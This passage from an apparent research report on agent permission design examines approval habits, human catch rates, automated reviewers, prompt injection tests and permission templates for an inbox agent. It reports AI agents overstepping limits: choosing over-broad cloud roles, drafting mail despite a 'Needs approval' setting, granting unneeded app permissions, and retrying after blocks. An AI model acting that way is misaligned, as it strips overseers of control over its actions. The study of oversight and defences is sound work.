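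The first group's unticked list is a more careful design than most real screens. After typing a request into a real product, a user may see a mail provider's consent screen that offers access to the whole account or nothing. A preset menu that seems to grant broad access compared with the unticked list could seem restrictive compared with that screen. Adding a fourth group with such a screen would show how much the conclusion about presets depends on the comparison, but it would require another 385 people.

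Because everyone starts with the same inbox job, the design so far can't show whether menus lead people to hand over new work. To measure that, the researchers could ask participants at the end whether the agent should take on anything else. The first group would get another empty box, and the others would get six templates for jobs such as paying bills or booking travel. The researchers would then count the extra jobs people handed over and the permissions they granted for them.

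## Telling careful approval from habitual approval

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, Anthropic reported in August 2026. That sounds like rubber-stamping, but a perfect reviewer would approve just as many if 97% of the requested actions were harmless. Suppose four imaginary users each see 1,000 prompts, one of them dangerous:

| User | Harmless actions refused | Dangerous action refused? | Approval rate |
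|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, refuses only danger | 0 | Yes | 99.9% |
| Reads nothing | 0 | No | 100% |
| Fussy about methods, alert to danger | 29 | Yes | 97.0% |
| Fussy about methods, blind to danger | 30 | No | 97.0% |

The two fussy users have the same approval rate, but only one of them provides any protection. Most real refusals are probably fussy too, since Anthropic thinks most prompts concern safe, routine commands.

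Changes in the approval rate are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in an earlier post. The rise to 97% could mean that people had stopped reading the requests, or that newer models were making fewer bad ones.

A better measure is the catch rate, the share of prompts people refuse out of those they should refuse. It should be considered together with the share of harmless actions they refuse, because someone who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but also blocks every harmless action.

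### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

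Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous commands. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With so many testers, chance could shift the overall figure by only about two points either way, but the test may not represent ordinary work well. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have read the command and approved it because they assumed the environment was disposable. That would make people look more careless than they are at work. Knowing that someone was watching, however, could have made them more careful than usual.

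The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command appeared. People who get through 50 prompts in a session may be fast clickers who would also have missed the command at the start. Anthropic also sells the automated reviewer it was comparing with the testers, so it would be useful for someone without a commercial interest to repeat the study.

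People did much better in Yan's experiment, where the 34 participants who had to approve every action refused about 60% of those that went beyond the request. But they saw only 18 prompts, seven of them for overreach, so they had frequent reminders to stay alert. The prompts also described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount. The catch rate evidently depends on the prompts as well as the person, so it won't always be 13.6%.

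### Why people reject more plans than actions

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. But plans may also be wrong more often, or depend more on personal preference, since there are more ways to organise a new feature than to run a project's tests.

In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) recorded the comments and requests 16 developers made while reviewing plans in the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of the 54 they recorded, 12 concerned how the plan was presented, eight steered the session, seven constrained the choice of implementation, and seven corrected or added requirements. Most of the rest asked for explanations, detail or tests. Developers often reject a plan to ask for another draft, so much of the 39%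 is probably editing. The rate also varies by product. Felder and colleagues cite a different system whose users approved 82% of plans.

There is also little sign that people are good at catching bad plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people worked through six everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card, with an agent built on the now very old GPT-3.5. Three of the six plans had a known flaw. Participants who could not edit the plans distrusted the flawed ones only about 13% of the time on average, close to the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. The two rates are close partly by chance, because some of the flaws were technical, such as one step that contained two actions. Still, people can reject plans often and catch few of the bad ones.

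Interviews suggest the same. Six of ten practitioners told Felder and colleagues that they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or skipped the reading, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. To find out whether people read plans more carefully than permission prompts, researchers would have to put the same dangerous step in a plan for some people and in a prompt for others, then see whether more people catch it in the plan.

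### Habituation and its rivals

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Researchers knew it was a problem for security warnings long before AI agents. In 2012, Android users saw an app's permissions once, in a list they had to accept before installing it. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that 17% of their participants paid attention to the list, and 3% of the people they surveyed online could answer three questions about what permissions meant. Android has since changed how it asks, so these figures don't describe it today, but a task template with twelve permissions looks much like that old screen.

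People don't ignore every warning, however. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Felt reported that browser users clicked through at most about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. They clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, many of which were false alarms.

A third of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about coding agent permissions said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" as similar requests kept coming. Another, in the *Waypoint* interviews, said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

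Experience can also make people less careful because the agent has proved reliable. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this justified trust from habit, using 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Approval by 400 repeat reviewers rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

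Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. This argument is weaker than it looks because reviewers comment when they find something wrong, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, so their code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality over time.

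Habituation within a session also can't explain most of the failures in Anthropic's test, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit from their own work, or they may not have understood a command or thought it mattered.

### Signs of rubber-stamping in everyday use

Most vendors and employers have no planted prompts to go by, and asking people how carefully they read is a poor substitute. Salerno and colleagues found that 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% admitted approving by default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of 203 developers, found that reviewing code carefully did not always mean approving actions carefully. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved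 at least one type of action without a close look. The share among the other developers was 67%, too small a difference to rule out chance.

Reviewers' confidence doesn't help distinguish careful approval from habitual approval either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. When participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

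Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone to the repair. For a permission prompt, the equivalent measure is the delay before the click. A fast click proves little by itself, since anyone who knows `npm test` can read it properly in half a second. Comparing each person's delay on routine prompts with their delay on requests to delete or send would be more informative, because someone who is reading should slow down for those requests.

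In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted wrong suggestions in a code-completion tool that 55 students were using. Students who accepted more suggestions with the tab key also tended to accept more of the wrong ones (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect). Part of this correlation is built in, because a student who accepts every suggestion also accepts every wrong one. Students who spent longer looking at suggestions tended to accept fewer wrong ones, but this correlation was much weaker, at −0.26.

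Any of these measures can also misclassify people who examined the work but missed the problem as people who didn't examine it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants checked beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, but fixed only 28 of the defects. Many reran an example that could not have exposed the problem. Five times, participants produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 developers, describes a similar shortcut, in which developers treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. Telling such people to pay attention won't help much, because they already are and need to know what to look for.

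### Does choosing a template lower attention?

After a person picks the "Tidy my inbox" template, the agent might ask to create a rule that forwards old newsletters to an archive address. The request seems like part of a job the person has already approved, so they may not notice that the address belongs to a stranger.

No published experiment appears to have given the same suspicious prompt to people who chose a template and people who wrote their own request, so any effect of templates on approval has to be inferred from related evidence. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 63.6% checked unexpected requests more carefully. Of the 34 participants in Yan's experiment who had to decide on every action themselves, 88% let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post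 publicly that they were travelling. The call sounds like part of arranging a trip, but it's also less harmful than the post, so fit with the task may explain only some of the gap.

People can also let an earlier approval replace a later check. One developer who barely reviewed finished code explained to Felder and colleagues, "I already saw it," referring to the plan. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that people supervising an agent avoided more manipulative website designs than people working alone, but their attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen.

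A template could have the opposite effect, making people more careful, when a request plainly doesn't fit the task. Someone who chose a tidying job has a clear reason to refuse when the agent asks to pay an invoice, whereas someone who typed "sort out my email" might wonder whether that included paying invoices. If both effects are real, templates make people better at refusing strange requests but worse at refusing ones that look familiar, which are the kind an attacker would prefer. A test therefore needs both kinds, such as a request to pay an invoice and a request to add a forwarding rule. Researchers who tested only the invoice could conclude that templates make people more careful and miss the effect on familiar-looking requests.

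### One dangerous prompt every ten days

Suppose an agent shows a person 100 permission prompts a day and one in every 1,000 is dangerous. The person then meets a dangerous prompt once every ten days on average, after about 999 harmless ones. With a catch rate of 13.6%, they approve about 86 of every 100 dangerous actions. Over 250 working days, that comes to:

| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Dangerous actions approved per 100 | Approved per year, out of 25 |
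|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 95 | 24 |
| 13.6% | All of Anthropic's testers | 86 | 22 |
| 17% | Anthropic's testers early in a session | 83 | 21 |
| 60% | Yan's participants, for overreach | 40 | 10 |

The one-in-1,000 figure is invented. If the true rate were one in 10,000, all the yearly numbers would be ten times lower, but the same share of dangerous actions would get through. The person's impression of the prompts wouldn't change either, because almost every prompt they see would still be safe, and reading them would keep seeming like a waste of time.

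A person who stayed as fresh as they were at the start of a session would make only about three fewer bad approvals a year than a tired person would. To prevent many more, a designer has to change what the prompt shows or what happens after the person clicks.

### Remedies and what they cost

Showing fewer prompts gives people more time for each. Someone willing to spend five minutes a day on approvals has three seconds per prompt if there are 100 and thirty seconds if there are ten. If the ten include all the dangerous ones, the rate of dangerous prompts rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, which should also make reading them feel more worthwhile. But somebody has to choose the 90 actions that no longer need approval, and any dangerous action among them goes ahead without anyone having a chance to refuse it.

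People often can't tell what they are approving, a different weakness that plain statements of consequence address. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it analysed. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. In the inbox, a prompt that says "Create filter" could instead say "Send a copy of all future mail to an address outside your contacts. You can't get back copies already sent." Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone and how.

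In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes in their agents' code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review, though this is only a correlation. Knowing about the dangers showed no such benefit. Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavier use of agents didn't explain the difference. A general warning about agents therefore seems a poor substitute for a description of the specific action a person is asked to approve.

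But software has to write that description, and wrongly telling people that an action can be undone is worse than showing them a cryptic command. A clear description can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

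Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. The inbox agent could ask once to archive 240 threads and draft six replies, listing any unusual items first. *Waypoint*, the system that Felder and colleagues built, breaks a plan into assumptions, decisions and checks that people can challenge individually. Developers using it asked for more tests and corrected more of the required behaviour. Review and revision also took an average of 18.0 minutes instead of 8.2. Developers were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan.

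People can also make a plan worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, participants who could edit the plans lowered the average quality of all three that started out correct. Agents also don't always follow the plan. When Felder and colleagues had agents carry out plans from the ordinary plan modes, the agents failed to follow seven of the 18 commitments that developers had added. A program therefore has to compare the agent's actions with the approved plan and ask for approval again when they differ, which brings back some of the prompts.

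A delay with an undo button lets the person decide after seeing the result. The agent could hold outgoing mail for ten minutes, or move deleted messages to a folder that empties after 30 days. This helps with mistakes that people notice, such as a missing thread, but does little about a forwarding rule they never see. Holding a message is also a nuisance when the reply is urgent. Undo can also become an excuse for careless approval. Some of the developers who accepted plans they didn't understand did so because they could reverse the work later.

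Planted test prompts are the only remedy here that also measures the problem. The program occasionally shows a request that the person should refuse, takes no action whatever they answer, and then tells them whether they answered correctly. With one planted prompt per person, a company of 500 people could estimate its overall catch rate (the share of planted requests that people refuse) to within about four percentage points. Estimating one person's catch rate to within 20 points takes about 24 prompts, or nearly six months at one a week, so the results are better suited to judging a template than to disciplining an employee.

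The tests involve deception. Hutchison and colleagues didn't warn their students about the wrong suggestions, and a university ethics board approved this in advance. An employer could announce that tests happen without saying when, though this would make people somewhat more careful than usual. People may also learn to recognise the tests instead of the danger, particularly if the planted commands are cruder than real ones.

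Some evidence suggests that the feedback would help. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results from the first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for part of the rise. Seeing a single failure may make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a failure they could see, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the drop may be exaggerated, but if attention fades nearly that fast, a monthly test would measure rubber-stamping without reducing it much.

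## Dividing decisions between people, standing rules and automated reviewers

Because people miss so many dangerous prompts, a designer may prefer to leave some decisions to standing rules or an automated reviewer. In August 2026, Yan compared both with ordinary prompts.

### What happened when people wrote their own rules

Yan had 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervise the same simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Their goals for the day required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading recent bank transactions.

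One group decided whether to allow or refuse each of the 18 actions. In another, an automated reviewer let eight actions through and asked the person about the other ten. The rest first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five of the 18 actions fitted none of these kinds and ran without a prompt.

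| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Time spent deciding | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| An automated reviewer, which referred some actions to the person | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| Standing rules that the person had written | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules | 40% |

After adjustment for the order of the actions, the rule writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automated reviewer, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions went ahead in every group. The rule writers didn't save a reliable amount of time, and they felt about as much in control as everyone else.

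Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", so most left the decision to a later prompt. The "ask" rules turned 199 overreach actions back into prompts, and people approved 66.8% of them. The group that saw every action approved only 40.3% of its overreach prompts.

"Ask" was the most common choice even for private information, where 23 of the 35 rule writers chose it and only ten chose "never". Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a ban would have blocked no legitimate action. The rule writers couldn't know which actions would come up, so choosing "ask" was reasonable. A template author knows what the job involves and can write the ban for them.

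### Why the rule writers approved more

Comparing 66.8% with 40.3% can exaggerate the difference, because the two groups saw different prompts. People who were asked to approve every action saw all seven overreach actions. Rule writers saw prompts only for actions they had set to "ask", so anyone firmly against an action had probably banned it and was not counted for that action.

Yan's figures limit how much selection could matter. For spending, 31 of the 35 rule writers chose "ask", and 19 of those 31 (61%) approved a $25 airport lounge pass. If the other four would all have refused it, the rate would have been 54%, still well above the 32% among people who approved everything. For reading private messages, 12 rule writers had chosen a different rule, and the same assumption lowers the rate from 74% to 49%, compared with 35% among people who approved everything. Selection could therefore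 explain more than half of the gap for private messages but only about a quarter of it for the lounge pass.

The 20-point difference in blocked overreach avoids this problem because it counts every overreach action, whether or not anyone saw a prompt. But after randomly assigning people to the three designs, Yan recruited 19 more for the rule-writing group alone to bring its size closer to the others. Those late recruits might have differed from everyone else. They didn't create the gap, since it was already 25.0 points among the first 100 submissions, collected before the extra recruitment. However, that sample has only 16 rule writers, and the plausible range for its gap is about 10 to 40 points.

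The study can't show what caused the higher approval, because the groups differed in when people decided, how many prompts they saw and which actions the prompts concerned. People who had written a rule may have felt they had already been careful. They may also have seen a prompt that followed from their own rule as part of the plan. Fatigue is a less likely explanation, because the rule writers saw fewer prompts than the people who were asked to approve every action. A better-controlled experiment would show everyone the same prompts and have only half the participants write rules first.

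Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, since some people may have been glad of the insurance once the assistant suggested it. However, before the simulation, participants had said how an assistant should handle an example of each action. In 56 cases, a rule writer had answered "never" and later got a prompt about a matching action. Rule writers approved the action in 24 of those cases.

Yan suggests that a rule screen should show which actions each choice would prompt the user to approve, and how often. The program could also turn repeated approvals into a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one person while still asking about new recipients. Both ideas make "ask" look less like a safe middle setting, but the study didn't test them.

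By contrast, the automated reviewer referred ten actions to people, including all seven overreach actions, but people then approved 46% of the overreach actions. If the reviewer had blocked all ten instead, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the task needed, including the ride to the airport.

### How Claude Code's automated reviewer decides

The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode can block actions, but most actions never reach it. According to Anthropic's engineering account, three kinds of action run without review: using tools from a fixed list that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files; actions that match a person's narrow standing rules; and edits inside the project folder, which people can inspect and undo later. Shell commands, web requests, and actions involving outside services or files elsewhere on the computer go to the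 reviewer.

The review has two stages. A fast filter first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. The model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, only if the filter blocks an action. The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also allows a few dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

In the original design, the reviewer saw only the person's messages and the agent's tool requests. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action, and tool results because they can contain hostile instructions. If an email told an inbox agent to forward the mailbox, this kind of reviewer would see the forwarding request but not the email. The drawback is that it can't check where a detail came from. When someone says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a particular job, the reviewer can't tell whether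 the agent looked up which one the person meant or guessed.

The reviewer then compares the action with more than twenty rules, which cover actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security, using credentials the agent found by chance, and changing things that belong to other people. It checks a short list of exceptions and then determines whether the person authorised this particular action. A vague request doesn't authorise every way of fulfilling it. "Clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them from the shared server. Anthropic reports an internal case in which someone asked for read-only access to billing and the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The reviewer blocked the action before it took effect.

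Some actions stay blocked even when the person asks for them. By design, the reviewer never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Anyone who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. An organisation can add other actions for the reviewer to block even on request.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the refusal. Claude Code goes back to asking the person after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If nobody is there to ask, the run ends.

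That limit matters because an agent can try more than once. Suppose a reviewer misses 7% of attacks and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is then 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true chance is probably lower, but the miss rate per action still understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

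Anthropic published the first three results below in March and Anthropic published the other two in August, by which time the reviewer had changed.

| What the reviewer judged | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by the agents of Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands planted in permission prompts | Missed 11% |
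| Artificial attacks written by Apollo Research, a safety organisation | Missed 7%, down from 12% before changes |

The 52 real cases most closely resemble what an ordinary user faces, but with so few, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when someone said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), the reviewer took that as permission to overwrite the project's history. Attempts to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions did more harm than good.

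The automated reviewer's performance on the planted commands didn't decline in longer sessions. The human testers caught 13.6% of these commands, including only six that the reviewer had missed. Adding a tired person's checks to the reviewer's would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. But these commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the 52 real cases depended on what somebody had meant.

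Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the person asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly asked for, at the level of deleting records from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

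This comparison is limited because auto mode was still optional, so the people using it may have been more careful or doing safer work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or how often each kind was flagged.

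In a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, nearly all the resistance of Anthropic's latest models came from the models themselves, not the automated reviewer. The testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the models without a reviewer, and none succeeded in auto mode, which adds one. Automated review made a larger difference with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's reviewer. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

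Yan also cites an independent stress test in which automated permission systems missed some cases when requests were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Can a reviewer know what a person wants?

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that a better model can't by itself decide what an agent should be allowed to do. Whether an agent may delete the temporary files in a folder depends on how its owner works. The request often doesn't include that information, and a better model can't recover what nobody gave it. An attacker who can deceive the agent may also be able to deceive the model guarding it. By contrast, a rule such as "read only this folder" puts what the person wants in a form that a program can check every time.

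Wang and colleagues supported this by counting the controls offered by 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let people limit what the agent could access, 15 asked for approval during the work and 14 let people write rules. None, by their count, relied on a model to infer from the request whether the person intended an action. They took this as a sign that companies had learned from experience to keep people involved.

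That part of the argument is out of date, because product counts no longer show that the industry prefers human approval. Anthropic had already described auto mode in March, and its reviewer reads the person's messages for this purpose, so the paper's count of zero was doubtful when it appeared in May. Automated review has since become the default for interactive Claude Code sessions, and Codex offers it as an option. The companies haven't removed people altogether, since Claude Code applies a person's bans before an action reaches the reviewer and returns to the person after repeated blocks.

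The argument about missing information has held up better. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer's most common error was mistaking a vague request for consent, which is where Wang and colleagues would expect it to fail. Anthropic hides tool results from the reviewer, which partly addresses Wang and colleagues' worry about attackers, because hostile text can then affect the reviewer only through the agent.

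Even so, only a person can say what they want, and a click on "Allow" is often a poor record of it. Almost half the time, the rule writers in Yan's study approved actions of a kind they had said should never happen. Wang and colleagues accept that today's prompts work badly, and want models to help people state their wishes, for example by drafting rules for a person to edit or by finding ambiguities in a task before it starts. An inbox agent could first ask whether unanswered mail should stay where it is. That question would settle more than a prompt for each thread, and the person would answer it while still thinking about the job.

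The same authors point out that permissions mostly grow. Each "always allow" adds another, and they found only two products, Cursor and OpenClaw, that offered any way to narrow what an agent could reach. Automated review doesn't stop this growth. Claude Code sets aside the broadest grants in auto mode, but narrower ones still accumulate and let matching actions skip the reviewer.

### "Needs approval", but not from the person

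To divide decisions sensibly, people also need to know who is making them. In mid-2026 Michael and Roesner connected the Claude chatbot to a test Gmail account and set the permission for creating drafts to "Needs approval". Claude created a draft without asking. In the browser's log, the request was tagged `approvalRequired: false`, and when the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

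They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a person who wanted no request to go through unseen had to block the tool.

The harm in this case was small. The researchers had asked for an email, and a draft reaches nobody until someone sends it. A sensible template might well allow drafts without an approval prompt. But a person who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably believe that they were the one approving, and might connect a more sensitive account because of that. An administrator who measured oversight by counting prompts would also be misled.

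Codex handled this better. It had a separate setting for automated review that was off by default, although the setting applied to every tool in the session. ChatGPT's agent mode works in a remote browser and offered no permission settings for it. Agent mode opened Gmail there without asking, while the ordinary chat mode asked first.

Michael and Roesner examined closed products from the outside, and such products change quickly. In October, Anthropic at least told people that an automated check would review the agent's actions in most Claude apps. A template could do the same by labelling its settings "Ask me" and "Let a model decide", and by logging who or what approved each action.

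### When the agent answers the prompt itself

An agent that operates a phone or a browser encounters permission pop-ups meant for people, and nothing stops it from pressing "Allow". *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how four models handle these pop-ups by interrupting 67 tasks in five Android apps, for a total of 1,072 trials. The pop-ups ranged from necessary to intrusive. In one trial, an agent was setting an alarm when the clock app requested microphone access so that people could stop alarms by voice.

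The models granted between 25.6% (GPT-5) and 69.2% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the permissions that the task didn't need. The type of task made a large difference. In one pop-up, the calendar app asked for access to contacts in order to share playlists, which makes little sense. The four models together granted this request in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 trials when the same pop-up appeared during a calendar task.

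The title attributes this to a drive to complete the task, and the models often justified approvals that way in their written reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that this reasoning may not reflect what led to the approvals. But the experiment does establish that models approve a request more readily when it appears to be part of the job. For an inbox agent, one such request would be a forwarding rule presented as part of archiving.

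When the researchers told the models to work out whether each permission was strictly necessary and to deny it otherwise, unneeded grants fell to 0–1.5%, but grants of necessary permissions also fell, from 68–100% to 16–53%. A shorter reminder worked fairly well for Gemini 3 Flash, cutting unneeded grants to 22.7% and keeping 94% of the necessary ones, but it halved GPT-5's necessary grants. The study used one agent framework, five apps and artificial pop-ups, so its results don't establish a general error rate, but they do show that an instruction tuned on one model may badly impair another.

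Preselected options influence models on shopping pages as well as on permission menus. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents built on six models shop in a simulated grocery shop, choosing between two products in each of six categories. They varied which product the shop preselected, so an agent that ignored the preselection would have picked the preselected product half the time. Agents with reasoning switched off picked it about 92% of the time, and agents set to reason at length picked it about 86% of the time.

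Reasoning made agents only slightly less likely to follow defaults, and it made them slightly more likely to follow a different cue, a label saying that a product had the highest customer satisfaction. An agent loses nothing by taking the preselected tomatoes, though, and a default might have less influence if it conflicted with something the person had asked for.

The sentence beside a default can matter more than which model reads it. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had seven models play two games about shared resources. In one, each player takes between 0 and 30 units from a common pool. The researchers filled in a number beforehand and measured how much this raised the model's probability of choosing it.

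| Wording beside the number in the common-pool game | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|
| Pre-selected, and you can change it | 53 points |
| Pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 70 points |
| Shown by default, and you can select whatever you prefer | 42 points |
| Suggested by the system, and you choose | 70 points |

Small changes in wording greatly changed some models' choices. When the default was 26, which no strategy in the game recommends, GPT-5.4 chose it with a probability of 27% under the first wording and 88% under the second. Stressing freedom of choice weakened the default's effect in both games, while calling the default a system suggestion strengthened its effect only in this one. Montero-Porras and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning where they could and recorded a single choice in each game, so a working agent may respond differently. They also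 cite research by Cherep and colleagues in which agents reacted to nudges, sometimes much more strongly than people do.

These experiments are a reason not to let the agent doing the work answer its own permission prompts. None of them tested a separate reviewer like Claude Code's, which receives the requested action but no preselected button. If a pop-up appears, the program should stop the agent and pass the request, along with the original task, to a person or a separate reviewer. A template that tells the agent to "accept any dialogs that appear" removes that check.

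### Assigning the twelve inbox permissions

For "Tidy my inbox", a ban is the best choice for any action that tidying never requires, because the person loses nothing and the ban holds even if a model is deceived. Prompts to the person should be rare and limited to things they can judge from what is on the screen. Automated review suits frequent actions that people can reverse, since the reviewer will miss some mistakes.

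Archiving is the one action here that fits that description, but a reviewer that is given only a message number can't recognise a letter from the tax office. The program has to add the sender's address and whether the person has replied. It should leave out the text of the message, which a stranger may have written to mislead the reviewer.

The task doesn't need permission to send messages or save attachments, but the table keeps both available on request. People will occasionally want one of these permissions, and answering a single prompt may keep them from switching on everything. Neither prompt should offer "always allow".

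| Permission | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages | Allow, for recent mail | Every step depends on it, so prompts would mostly teach people to click |
| Apply labels | Allow | A wrong label is easy to see and remove |
| Write drafts | Allow | Nothing leaves the mailbox until the person sends it |
| Archive messages | Automated review | There are too many threads to ask about, and a person can retrieve one that the reviewer gets wrong |
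| Send messages | Ask, showing the full text and recipients | Nobody can recall a sent message, and only the person knows whether it says what they mean |
| Save attachments to cloud storage | Ask, showing who can open the folder | The need is occasional, and the person can judge whether those people should see the file |
| Delete permanently | Forbid | Archiving clears the inbox just as well, and Yan's rule writers approved 17 of 29 prompts to delete an old timesheet |
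| Create forwarding rules | Forbid in every mode | Tidying never needs one, and a rule goes on copying mail after the job ends |
| Open links in messages | Forbid | A web address can carry private text out, and a reviewer would have to judge every address |
| Edit contacts | Forbid | The person may not notice a changed phone number for months |
| Read contacts | Forbid | Sorting works without it, and "ask" protects private data poorly: Yan's rule writers approved 32 of 46 such prompts |
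| Read the calendar | Forbid | The same weakness applies, and the person can add a date to a draft |

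## Deciding who may write and change templates

The settings in that table last only until someone edits the template. If its author changes "Send messages" from "Ask" to "Allow", every agent started from the new version can message strangers in its owner's name without asking first. A company that uses templates must therefore decide who can edit them and who else must approve the changes.

### Why a template author sets policy

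A template's author has to choose a setting for every permission, even if that setting is "off". *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021), a review of 61 studies, makes the same point about anyone who designs a default. People who add the template start from the author's choices, and some end up with a permission only because the author preselected it. The author is deciding in advance what an agent may do in the name of people the author doesn't know, which is the kind of decision that companies and governments treat as policy.

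*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agent skills. Besides working methods, a skill can contain access restrictions, required tests and limits on scope, so the paper calls skills "carriers of governance as much as carriers of capability".

An update to a template can affect more people than the original default did. New users go through a set-up screen, but a vendor that hosts the template can change it for everyone and give the agents of 10,000 existing users a new permission without showing those users any screen. Only users who notice the change and switch it off avoid it.

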